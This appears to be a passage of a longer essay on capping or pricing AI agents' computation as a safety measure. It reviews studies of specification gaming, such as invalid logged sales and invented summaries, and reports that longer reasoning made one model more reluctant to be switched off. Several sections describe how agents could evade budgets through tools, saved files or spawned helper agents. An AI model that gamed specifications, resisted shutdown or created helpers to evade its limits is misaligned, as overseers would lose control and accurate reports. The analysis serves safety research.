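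Gema and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 simple questions that contained irrelevant material. It was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% when they asked it to reason for longer. When the irrelevant material was snippets of computer code, its accuracy dropped to about 80%, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning. In the longer reasoning traces, the models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material.

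Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Including examples of other students and their grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning by specifying a number of tokens or a setting such as "low" or "high". In the natural version, they asked each question five times without mentioning a budget and ranked the answers by length of reasoning. The natural version produced some of the most striking declines in accuracy. On the counting task with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% when its reasoning was shortest and 30%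 when it was longest.

However, the natural version is weak evidence about caps. A model may write more because it is already confused, in which case cutting it off would stop the writing without producing the right answer. On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues saw stronger and more consistent declines in the natural version than in the controlled one, as we would expect if confusion caused the extra writing. They suggest another explanation, that an explicit budget may keep the model from exploring aimlessly. Only the controlled version changes the budget, and even there the models followed the requested length rather loosely.

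Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to reveal declines in accuracy as reasoning grew longer, so the results don't show how common such declines are. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

*CLASHarness* (2026) describes a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, with at most 20 steps per round regardless of reasoning effort. Raising the effort from low to high significantly improved the results of five of the ten newer models tested and left four unchanged. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose success rate dropped from 13.5% to 3.0%. At high effort, it fell into repetitive loops of reasoning and reached the step cap in 92% of its failed rounds.

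Most of the agents did as well or better with more reasoning. Across the ten models, however, those that used more reasoning tokens per round generally had lower success rates, with a correlation of about −0.7. This may be because weak models reason at length when they are struggling. A regulator who looked only at the comparison between models might think that a tighter cap would make the agents more successful.

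Training can also reverse the effect of longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained audio model's accuracy collapse and gave no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for unnecessary reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, which occurred at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

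### Making the sales quota

A model's accuracy on puzzles is weak evidence of whether it will exploit a flaw in its instructions or scoring. Researchers call exploiting such a flaw specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings to measure it in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In another, it must summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and the automatic check accepts any summary in the right format. The model games the specification if it invents a summary of the missing article without saying that the article is missing.

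Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. Low meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high meant 16,000 for two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other models used their developers' own effort levels. All six models gamed the specification more often at high effort, averaged over the eight settings. The effect was weak, and the error bars overlapped for three models. It was strongest for OpenAI's models.

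The average combines settings with different results. Every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, the Claude models logged invalid sales less often at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had expected that more reasoning could either reduce or increase gaming. It gives a model that games a task by reflex a chance to reconsider, but it should increase gaming that results from deliberate planning.

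The settings also limit what the experiment can show about budgets. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that take little skill so that weaker models could carry them out. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether a model will use an obvious flaw. A budget could matter much more for a flaw that takes a long search to find. In a separate comparison, some of the weaker models made too little progress on the missing-article task to game it, which suggests that limited ability sometimes prevents gaming.

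That comparison tested the effect of training instead of reasoning effort. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the specification 32% to 170% more often than the version without it. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Capping reasoning tokens does not remove these trained habits.

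Instructing models in the prompt not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a low rate. In the sales task, gaming fell almost to zero. But someone has to know about an exploit to forbid it, while a compute cap doesn't require that knowledge.

### Checks that a tight cap leaves out

A tight cap could also make a model less careful without making its plans less ambitious, because the model proposes a plan first and checks it for side effects only if there is time left. The van's hazard checker, for example, got no time under the shortest deadlines.

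Exploiting a flawed score may also require less work than doing the task properly. In one of the multiple-choice settings, the model is told which wrong answer the grader will reward most. It can simply copy that answer, whereas finding the right one takes knowledge of the subject and perhaps some reasoning. This setting had some of the highest rates of gaming. A compute cap may therefore keep a model from solving a task honestly but still leave it enough compute to exploit the score.

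The closest evidence that tight caps can make a model less careful comes from the two Claude models in the same experiments. Their rate of gaming was at least as high with reasoning switched off as at any other setting, and it was lower with a small amount of reasoning. If this pattern is real, cutting the budget reduces gaming only down to a point, and cutting it further increases gaming again.

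The van example shows how that might happen. Suppose that, after training, half of the planner's first drafts use the pedestrian street, which saves the most time. Writing a route takes 40 tokens, and checking it takes another 60. The check misses one pedestrian route in ten, and if no route passes, the van takes its usual route.

| Cap | What the planner does | Chance of using the pedestrian street |
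|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | Writes one route | 50% |
| 100 tokens | Writes one route and checks it | 5% |
| 1,000 tokens | Writes and checks ten routes, then takes the fastest that passed | 40% |

The first 60 extra tokens are enough to run the check. The next 900 give the planner nine more chances to find a pedestrian route that the check misses. The middle cap is therefore the safest of the three, and an engineer who tested only the two larger caps would wrongly conclude that tightening the budget always helps.

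The Claude results may have a different cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that switching reasoning off might change a model's behaviour in a way that a small token limit does not. They also tested GPT-5 on a "minimal" setting but report no similar pattern.

Other results point the opposite way. Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being switched off. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. Without reasoning, it tended to deny any wish to survive, but with long reasoning it often expressed reluctance and questioned whether that reluctance was genuine. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it barely changed. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, although several models gave worse answers about accepting correction when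 reasoning was switched on. These are questionnaire answers, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do as agents.

None of these experiments separates an agent's care from its ambition. To do that, a researcher could give an agent a task that involves a hazard, and describe the hazard in a document the agent doesn't need to complete the task. At each token cap, the researcher would record how ambitious the agent's plan is and whether it read the document before acting. If the agent stops reading the document at a cap where its plans are still ambitious, tightening the cap to that level makes the agent more dangerous.

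## Fixed budgets, priced computation and the agent's own choice of when to stop

A compute cap leaves an agent no choice about when to stop thinking. An agent can instead decide for itself by weighing the likely benefit of further thought against the resources it would use. This is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform. Designers can therefore also limit search by penalizing computation, so that the agent chooses to use less of it.

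### What a computation is worth

A computation is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, worked this out for a program that, like the one in Horvitz's earlier paper, monitors an intensive-care patient with breathing trouble. The program should recommend a ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold, and it can refine its estimate of that probability by computing for longer.

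Suppose that an unnecessary ventilator does 3 units of harm and that withholding a necessary one does 7, so the program should recommend a ventilator when the probability that the patient needs it is above 0.3. The program's current estimate of that probability is 0.5, so recommending the ventilator now has an expected harm of 1.5. If the finished calculation is equally likely to give 0.2 or 0.8, the program would withhold the ventilator in the first case and recommend it in the second, and the expected harm would be 1.0. Finishing the calculation is therefore worth 0.5 units. If each minute of delay does 0.1 units of harm, the program should finish only if it needs less than five minutes. But if the calculation could only give 0.4 or 0.6, the program would recommend the ventilator either way, and finishing would not reduce the expected harm.

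In general, the value of a computation is

(expected utility of acting after it − utility of acting now) − cost of the computation

An agent should stop computing and act once no amount of further computing has positive value. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that Russell and Wefald treated the choice of computations as a sequence of decisions and used this approach to control search in the board game Othello.

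An agent that looks only one computation ahead can stop too early. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate this uncertain option, but each simulation slightly reduces the agent's utility. If the first simulation succeeds, the uncertain option looks better, with a 5/9 chance of success. One more simulation has no value on its own, because a failure would only make the two options equal again. But two failures in a row would change the agent's choice, so continuing can be worthwhile if each simulation reduces utility by a small enough amount.

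Hay and colleagues also proved that if each computation lowers the agent's utility by c, the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. A single run can still take many more. In the example, each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of producing one success and one failure, which leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

### Deciding how long to decide

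Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. If the van's planner spends 20 seconds working out whether to plan for another minute, it delays the van by 20 seconds. To decide whether those 20 seconds are worthwhile, it would need another estimate, and so on without end.

Estimating the value of further computation is not necessarily easier than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than choosing the action. Lieder, Callaway and colleagues say in *Learning to select computations* (2017) that choosing computations optimally is intractable. They trained a system to approximate the optimal choice, using the fact that the value of a computation lies between its value one step ahead and the value of perfect information.

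Designers can avoid the regress by doing the metareasoning in advance. Eric Horvitz and colleagues suggested analysing a program's behaviour offline and storing the resulting rules. *Bounded optimality*, a page on Horvitz's website, lists a 1990 report in which he and Jack Breese calculated how best to divide time between metareasoning and solving the problem.

A crude rule can also work well. *Heuristic Search When Time Matters* (Burns, Ruml and Do, 2013) describes one by Shekhar and Dutta. In its simplest form, the rule stops planning once planning has taken as long as the best plan so far would take to carry out. Planning and execution together then take at most twice the shortest possible total time. Stopping earlier would have left a plan that takes at least as long to carry out as the current one, and stopping later would mean spending at least as long on planning, so neither could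 cut the total by more than half. The rule needs no estimate of the value of computation, but it could make the van wait an hour before a one-hour round.

A fixed compute budget ends the regress of computing how long to compute. The designer sets the limit, so the agent uses no computation deciding when to stop. But the designer then has to judge how much computation is worthwhile, usually before seeing the problem.

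### A cap chosen without the curve

The van's planner does best with three minutes, but the firm knows this only because it has measured the performance profile. Without the profile, the firm might choose one minute or six and lose about a third of the net saving. Even the profile wouldn't be enough to set the cap if the cap is also supposed to protect people from a flawed score.

Lowering a compute cap can also change an agent's method. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that receives a text in four parts over three seconds. A question arrives one second after the last part, and the answer is due half a second later. If the system indexes every part as it arrives, it always answers correctly and on time, using 3.25 seconds of processor time in total, including writing the answer. A budget of 2.75 seconds is too small for this. The only strategy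 Zhang lists that can still meet the deadline is to guess the question early and prepare for that one, which works 60% of the time in the example.

On the other hand, a cap doesn't depend on what the agent expects to gain. A planner that wrongly predicts an enormous benefit from another minute of search still has to stop when it reaches the cap.

### The ticket machine

Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, considers charging an agent for thinking. An embedded agent's thinking is part of the world it acts on, so its objective can include the computation it uses. Kinniment's example is a slot machine that prints tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. A player can buy any number of tickets at a price c each and then cash in the best one for the amount printed on it. The tickets represent plans, and the price represents the computation needed to find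 and evaluate one.

If the best ticket so far is worth m, the next ticket beats it with probability 1 − m, and by (1 − m)/2 on average when it does. Buying another ticket therefore has an expected gain of (1 − m)²/2. The player should stop when this is less than c, which happens once m exceeds

1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. One ticket in five exceeds it, so on average the player buys five tickets for a total of 0.1 and cashes in one worth 0.9. With c = 0.00005, the threshold is 0.99, and on average the player buys 100 tickets for a total of 0.005 and cashes in one worth 0.995. Cutting the ticket price by a factor of 400 increases the amount of search by a factor of 20.

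The player maximizes expected winnings throughout but behaves like a satisficer. Kinniment suggests that such an agent may have no reason to change its stopping rule, unlike a satisficer or quantilizer whose designers imposed the rule.

The result is also as mild as a quantilizer's choice, because the first ticket above the threshold is a random ticket from the top fraction √(2c). With c = 0.02, the player picks at random from the top fifth, so no ticket becomes more than five times as likely as in a single draw. With c = 0.00005, the limit is 100 times. For blind sampling, a price on computation can limit how improbable the chosen outcome is, much as a cap does.

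The strength of this limit depends on how much there is to win. Suppose the ticket values instead follow the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier for best-of-n, with a minimum of 1 and an average of 2. When the best ticket so far is worth m, another ticket has an expected gain of 1/m, so the player stops once m exceeds 1/c.

| Price per ticket | Threshold, uniform | Average tickets, uniform | Threshold, heavy-tailed | Average tickets, heavy-tailed |
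|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 400 million |

A cap would stop both players after five tickets, but at a price of 0.02 the second player would buy 2,500 on average, because every ticket has a small chance of an enormous payout. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the score, a price leads to the most search where high scores are least trustworthy.

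The designer therefore needs to know the distribution of scores to choose a suitable price, much as they would to choose a good cap. A price also does not set a firm maximum. Even with uniform tickets at 0.02 each, the player buys more than 20 about 1% of the time.

Kinniment thinks a real penalty would probably cover the computation used to carry out a plan as well as to choose it, and would therefore favour simple plans. Some extreme plans are simple, though, such as driving at top speed on every leg. A penalty can also encourage an agent to finish. Kinniment suggests that an agent working through increasingly hard puzzles might switch itself off if the penalty for further computation came to exceed the gain. All of this assumes that the agent can't avoid the penalty, for example by delegating its thinking to another system.

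### Paying for every minute

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed charging an agent for time. The agent maximizes

U(T) − λT

where U(T) is a score for the state of the world at time T, with a fixed minimum and maximum. The designer sets λ, and the agent chooses T along with its plan. Time runs from the start of the optimization, so the charge covers both thinking and acting.

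The agent will never choose a stopping time T greater than (U_max − U_min)/λ. It could stop immediately and get at least U_min, whereas continuing until T gets it at most U_max − λT. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per minute, the agent will stop within 100 minutes.

Linsefors preferred this to a fixed time horizon because the designer doesn't know when further effort will stop being useful. An agent that chooses T can finish an easy task early and spend longer on a hard one. She also thought time was easier to penalize than impact on the world, because it is a single quantity and measuring it doesn't require knowledge of human values.

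A reader objected that the agent still chooses the best combination of plan and T, so the optimization inside it may not be mild. This is a serious problem in the van example. Suppose the score is 1 if all five parcels have arrived and 0 otherwise, and the time penalty λ is 0.001 per minute. The usual route takes 100 minutes and the pedestrian street cuts this to 80, so the two plans score 0.90 and 0.92 after the penalty, and the agent sends the van down the pedestrian street. Raising λ to 0.002 doubles the difference between the scores. For a delivery agent, a penalty on time is nearly the same as the flawed driving-time objective.

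The bound on T rules out plans that take years, which may be useful for other tasks. But the same reader asked how anyone would set λ safely, and Linsefors herself pointed out that an agent unsure whether T has passed will keep acting as if it hasn't, since nothing after T affects its score. Its behaviour may become stranger as the chance that T hasn't passed shrinks. She suggested rewarding the agent for being switched off at time T, but knew of no good objective definition of being switched off.

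### The best program for the machine

Caps and prices both make computation scarce, and a designer who takes this scarcity seriously will look for the program that makes the best use of it. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better on average in the environments it faces. In symbols, the agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E)

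where l ranges over all programs for the machine M, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in the environments E. This includes any losses caused by delay.

A program can meet this definition even when perfect play is impossible. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must get the best results against a given group of opponents. No program can play perfect chess under tournament rules, and one that eventually found the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The definition also avoids the regress because it compares whole programs by their results, so a program that spends too long on metareasoning does worse.

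Russell and Subramanian found the best program for some simple cases, in which an agent has several decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead reduces the result's value by c, the best program runs the procedure for which quality minus c times running time is highest.

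In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of six seconds, the agent should run the five-second procedure. If time has a price instead, the agent should never strictly prefer that procedure, because the seven-second one is best at any price below 0.1 per second and none is worth running at any higher price. When returns don't diminish, raising the price may not change how long an agent searches until the price is high enough that the agent doesn't search at all.

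In all these cases, the budget limits how many steps the best program takes, but the program uses those steps as well as possible. A budget doesn't limit efficiency, so a developer who wants better results within it has to make the optimizer more efficient by putting computation where it helps most.

In *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, Carlin and Zilberstein (2011) prefer to define bounded rationality as an optimization problem with limited knowledge and computation.

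A developer can weaken the effect of a compute cap by writing a more efficient program than before, even if it isn't bounded-optimal. Bounded-optimal programs are out of reach for most tasks. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist, points out that designing one is itself intractable, and that someone must first specify which problems the agent should expect.

### Stopping on evidence

One way to raise efficiency is to watch a search as it runs. Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) introduced a technique that checks an anytime algorithm's progress and decides whether to stop, taking into account the cost of checking. They analysed it further in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001). In the simplest version, the value of having a plan of quality q at time t is

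V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and Σ P(q′ | q, Δt) × V(q′, t + Δt)

U(q, t) is the utility of stopping now. The sum is the expected value of continuing for another interval Δt, where P is the probability that the quality changes from q to q′. A program can solve this equation backwards from the latest possible stopping time and store the decisions in a table, so checking whether to stop takes almost no computation.

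Suppose each minute of planning for the van can raise the saving by at most one level, from 0 to 5 minutes, from 5 to 10, or from 10 to 20. The performance profile then determines how much another minute of planning adds to the saving on average.

| Best route so far saves | Gain from the second minute | Gain from the third | Gain from the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
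| 5 minutes | 1.94 | 1.30 | 1.06 |
| 10 minutes | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each minute of planning delays the van by one minute, so the planner should continue while the best route found so far saves 0 or 5 minutes and stop once it saves 10 or more. With a four-minute limit on planning, this rule saves an average of 4.34 minutes after subtracting the delay. Always planning for exactly three minutes saves an average of 3.95 minutes, although the average planning time is nearly the same.

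Monitoring also makes the van safer here by cutting the chance of the pedestrian route from 3% to 1%, because the planner usually stops once it finds a 10-minute saving. But it stops there only because the pedestrian route is hard to find. If another minute of planning had a 20% chance of turning a 10-minute saving into a 20-minute one, it would save two more minutes on average, and the planner would continue. A planner that could also choose where to look might raise the chance to 20% by checking the pedestrian streets directly.

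A well-chosen fixed setting can work better than monitoring. Burns and colleagues tested several ways of minimizing a weighted sum of search time and plan cost. When they had representative training problems, the best method was to choose in advance how greedily the search heads towards the goal. Monitoring did worse, partly because the underlying search doesn't take search time into account and may waste effort on plans that the monitor will discard.

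Burns and colleagues also wrote a search program, Bugsy, that takes its own search time into account when choosing which partial plan to extend. It needs no training problems, and it performed as well as some methods that do. In a demonstration on a video-game map, an agent using ordinary A* was still planning the shortest path, and had not moved, when the Bugsy agent reached the goal. A third agent, using a search designed only for speed, set off at once but took such a roundabout path that it arrived about 30 seconds after the A* agent.

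An agent can also learn when to stop searching. In *Dynamic Thinker* (2025), Wang trained an agent to pack items into a bag with a weight limit, penalizing it for every step of search. A perfect packing would score 1 before penalties. With a penalty of 0.002 per step, the agent averaged 3.0 steps per move and scored 0.933 after penalties. The best agent with a fixed search length used 9 steps and scored 0.900. When Wang raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.002, the learned search length fell from 7.9 steps to 3.0, but the score after penalties fell only from 0.981 to 0.933.

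Learning to stop was less reliable at high prices. In a version of the task with a bonus for perfect packing, the learning agent scored 1.212 at a price of 0.008, while the best fixed agent scored 1.600. These are toy problems, but they show an agent using much less computation when its price rises, with little loss of performance.

### Moving tokens to where they help

Allocation matters for language models too. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of tokens among many questions. They had a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 100 reasoning traces for each GSM8K arithmetic problem. To measure how the chance of a correct answer grew with the token budget, they made the model answer after every 16 tokens, up to 256.

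They then trained a small network to predict this curve before the language model starts to reason. The network uses the model's internal activity as the model reads the question, and activity from the middle layers gave the best predictions. A scheduler gives every question 16 tokens and allocates the rest of the budget in blocks of 16, each to the question with the largest predicted gain.

Predictive scheduling changed only how tokens were allocated, keeping the language model and the total number of tokens the same. It raised accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points over equal budgets, which closed more than half of the gap to a scheduler that knew the true curves.

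The gain appeared only when tokens were scarce. Above an average of roughly 96 to 128 tokens per question, the scheduler that used the middle-layer predictions did worse than equal budgets, because its errors began to outweigh its correct predictions. The scheduler may also neglect hard questions, whose chance of success stays near zero until the budget is large, much as Dean and Boddy's scheduler could neglect an object whose profile jumps late. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the predictor. Generating 100 lines of reasoning of up to 256 tokens for each of the 7,450 training questions takes up to 190 million tokens.

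The experiment shows that a given model's performance can vary under the same cap on total tokens, even without retraining. It measured correct answers to arithmetic problems, so it doesn't show that better allocation makes plans more extreme.

The same idea applies to the different kinds of work within one task. *Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) describes a controller that divides a user's budget among searching, sampling more answers and checking them, according to how much each is likely to improve reliability. On mathematics, question-answering and programming tasks, it used less of the budget to reach a given level of reliability, with comparable accuracy. A controller like this could make an agent safer if its measure of reliability includes the hazards people care about. If the measure leaves them out, the controller has no basis for allocating any of the budget to checking for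 them.

### Choosing computations less carefully

If efficient allocation lets an agent get more out of a budget, a designer could try to make the allocation less efficient, most simply by having the agent choose its computations at random. Such a planner would be a blind sampler, so the np bound would hold again, but finding a good plan could take far too much computation, as in the delivery round with 100 yes-or-no choices.

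A compromise is to use the scores but choose at random among the better options. Suppose a plan has ten steps with ten options each, and the options at each step save 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 minutes. In each case below, the planner scores all ten options at every step, so the amount of computation is the same.

| Choice at each step | Largest increase in a plan's probability | Average minutes saved |
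|---|---|---|
| Any option | None | 5.5 |
| One of the best five | 1,024 times | 8.0 |
| One of the best two | About 10 million times | 9.5 |
| The best option | 10 billion times | 10.0 |

The effect of choosing among the best two options multiplies over ten steps. To keep the whole plan within a factor of about 1,000, the planner has to choose from the better half of the options at every step. It then gains 2.5 of the 4.5 minutes that full optimization would add to a random plan. The loss would be greater for tasks where one wrong step ruins the plan. As with any quantilizer, the restraint helps only if people rarely make the harmful plans.

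Satisficing over computations would probably achieve less. The agent would perform the first computation whose expected gain exceeds some threshold. As with satisficing over plans, the outcome would depend on the order in which the agent considers its options. If a trained network suggested the most promising computations first, the agent would perform those.

Random or careless allocation also wastes computation meant for the checks that keep a plan safe. A more targeted remedy is for the designer to fix part of the allocation too. In the earlier example, where a route finder and a hazard checker share one second, the split with the highest combined quality gives the checker only 0.2 seconds. If the designer instead fixes an equal split, the checker's quality rises from 0.10 to 0.22, while the combined quality falls only from 0.65 to 0.61.

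## Computation that the budget does not count

The one-second cap on the route finder and the hazard checker limits only the work that the firm's timer counts. If the timer counts only processor time on the firm's own computer, the route finder could send the hard part of the problem to an outside mapping service, which might use an hour of processor time while the timer records a few milliseconds. This adds to the search already done during the planner's training, which the cap also leaves out.

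### Behind a tool call

Language-model agents get outside computation through tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, capped the number of times an agent could search the web or open a page while answering a question. They preferred this to a token cap because tool calls directly limit how much outside information an agent can get, and because it is often impractical to choose a token budget in advance for a task with many steps. To compare costs afterwards, they used

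total cost = cost of tokens + Σ (calls to tool i × price per call of tool i)

Under this formula, a search costs the same however much work the search engine does. That suits a firm that pays the bills, but it leaves out nearly all the computation inside the tool. A van planner capped at ten tool calls could use one to have an exact solver compare all 120 possible orderings.

Token counts also leave out some computation. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Task budgets* describes a token budget for a whole task, covering the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text. In the page's example, a model audits software for security problems, and the output of one command uses 2,800 tokens of the budget. The same output would use the same number of tokens if the command had run for a week.

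The count can also restart partway through a task. When a conversation gets long, the developer's program may replace the earlier steps with a summary. The server then has no record of how much the model has used, so the budget returns to its full size unless the program supplies the remainder. A program that summarized nine times without doing so could use ten budgets on one task. The budget is also advisory. A separate setting enforces a hard limit on output, but only for each request, and a task can take many requests. Anthropic offers the feature to help with pacing and cost, and it is probably adequate for that. A regulator who wanted to limit search would have to add up all the requests and decide where one task ends and the next begins.

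### One evaluation a night

If results carry over from one run to the next, a cap on each run doesn't limit the total. In the delivery round with 100 yes-or-no choices, for example, each right choice might save one minute. The firm lets the planner evaluate one plan a night and then switches it off, but a file on the disk keeps the best plan so far, its driving time and the number of the next choice to switch. On the first night, the planner evaluates a random plan and saves it. On each later night, it reads the file, switches one choice, evaluates the new plan and saves whichever plan is better.

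| Nights so far | Right choices, on average | Bits of optimization for that result | Right choices in the best of as many random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.9 | 50 |
| 11 | 55 | 2.4 | 58 |
| 21 | 60 | 5.1 | 59 |
| 51 | 75 | 21.8 | 61 |
| 101 | 100 | 100 | 63 |

Without the file, each night's plan would have about 50 right choices. With it, the planner finds the best of 2¹⁰⁰ plans in 101 nights, making at most one evaluation a night. The file needs to hold only 100 yes-or-no answers and two numbers. A round with 1,000 choices would take 1,001 nights and reach 1,000 bits. Since the cap doesn't limit the number of nights, the total search can grow indefinitely.

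The np bound on blind sampling still holds here, but n has to include the draws from every run that shares the file. If 1,000 runs make 1,000 draws each and each run passes along its best plan, together they amount to best-of-a-million. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of being a disastrous plan, the bound is one in 1,000 for a single run but 1 for all the runs together, so it no longer limits the risk.

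Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project that worked much this way. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Each session began with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents kept their code and progress notes in a shared repository. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of approaches that had failed. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system.

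The average session wrote about 70,000 tokens. A cap on each session would have limited what one session could do, but a script started a new session whenever one ended. More sessions didn't help indefinitely, though. Carlini reports that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, and that new features often broke old ones.

### 101 copies

The firm could also finish the delivery round's search in a single night by running 101 copies of the planner, each of which stays within the cap and evaluates one plan. One copy evaluates the starting plan, and each of the others evaluates that plan with a different choice switched. Combining all the switches that helped then gives the best plan.

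The benefit of running several agents at once depends on dividing the work among them. Carlini ran 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler developed over decades. A test program compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, so that each agent could work on bugs in different files. A count of Claude's tokens would leave out GCC, the outside tool that made the extra agents useful again.

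For some tasks, extra agents help mainly by adding computation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4, an older model, did 90.2% better on an internal research test when it could direct helper agents. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. On a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents about 15 times as many. A cap on each agent's tokens would not limit the total if the lead agent could always start another helper.

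### The lazy way to build a maximizer

A helper may also search much harder than the system that created it. Yudkowsky argues in the page on mild optimization at GreaterWrong that a sufficiently clever person who wanted to avoid hard work might build an AI system to do the job, because that is easier and takes only a bounded amount of effort. An agent that tries to keep its effort low could do the same, so a plan that takes little effort need not be mild.

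In terms of budgets, suppose an agent has a budget b and needs K units of computation to build or start a helper. The total search can then be as large as

(b − K) + H

where H is the helper's own search. H doesn't depend on b, so the agent's budget limits the total only if it is smaller than K. *The subagent problem is really hard* describes the same gap in an instruction to achieve some goal within a certain number of computer cycles. The agent can comply by creating another agent with the same goal and no restriction on cycles, as long as creating it fits within the limit.

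The size of K therefore matters a great deal. A reader of that post pointed out that people, though powerful minds, have found it very hard to build agents that share their goals, so some AI systems might be unable to do it either. Designing a more capable AI from scratch probably takes an enormous amount of computation, but starting another copy of an existing model takes very little. Carlini's script for launching session after session is eight lines long, and an agent with permission to run programs could write something similar in a few hundred tokens. A token cap low enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful work, so a designer would have to control what the agent can start. In recent tests, AI agents have exceeded the limits their developers set.

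Yudkowsky wants any measure of optimization to include the power of a second system that the AI builds, so that a plan to build a hard optimizer counts as optimizing too hard. A plan to build another mild optimizer could still be acceptable. He also wants the measure to cover what he calls daemons, optimizers that arise inside a system or in its surroundings, including as a side effect.

Counting bits can meet this demand if we measure the final outcome instead of the plan. Suppose one careful dispatcher in eight would hand a difficult round to the firm's old planner, which has no cap. Handing it over is a 3-bit plan. If the old planner sends the van down the pedestrian street, the outcome has 13 bits. A limit of ten bits would allow the plan but rule out the outcome. But to apply the limit to the outcome in advance, the firm would have to predict what the old planner will do, and that may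 take as much computation as running it.

Designers also have to decide which optimizers count. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment notes that an agent should be responsible for thinking it delegates but not for all the thinking people do in future, and that this distinction is very hard to specify. *The subagent problem is really hard* considers whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that communicate occasionally would count as a subagent. Its best definition of a subagent is a reactive intelligence with planning abilities. An agent could get around this definition by creating a successor that doesn't count as reactive under whatever test the designers use.

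### A bonus for fast drivers

A plan can also leave optimization running in the world without creating anything that looks like an agent. Yudkowsky's example is a thermostat, which keeps pushing a room towards one temperature. In the van example, the planner might recommend paying drivers a dollar for every minute they save. The planner stops computing after this one-sentence recommendation, but over the next few months the drivers try short cuts, tell one another about them and keep the ones that work. This is a hill-climbing search, and it may well lead them to the pedestrian street.

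Many firms pay such bonuses, so a rule against improbable plans might not exclude this one either. Yudkowsky would be sure that a satisficer stays mild only if all its thinking used fixed, known algorithms that do not maximize, and if it set up nothing in the world more complicated than a pocket calculator. These conditions would rule out the bonus scheme, but also a great many useful plans.

### Charging by the clock

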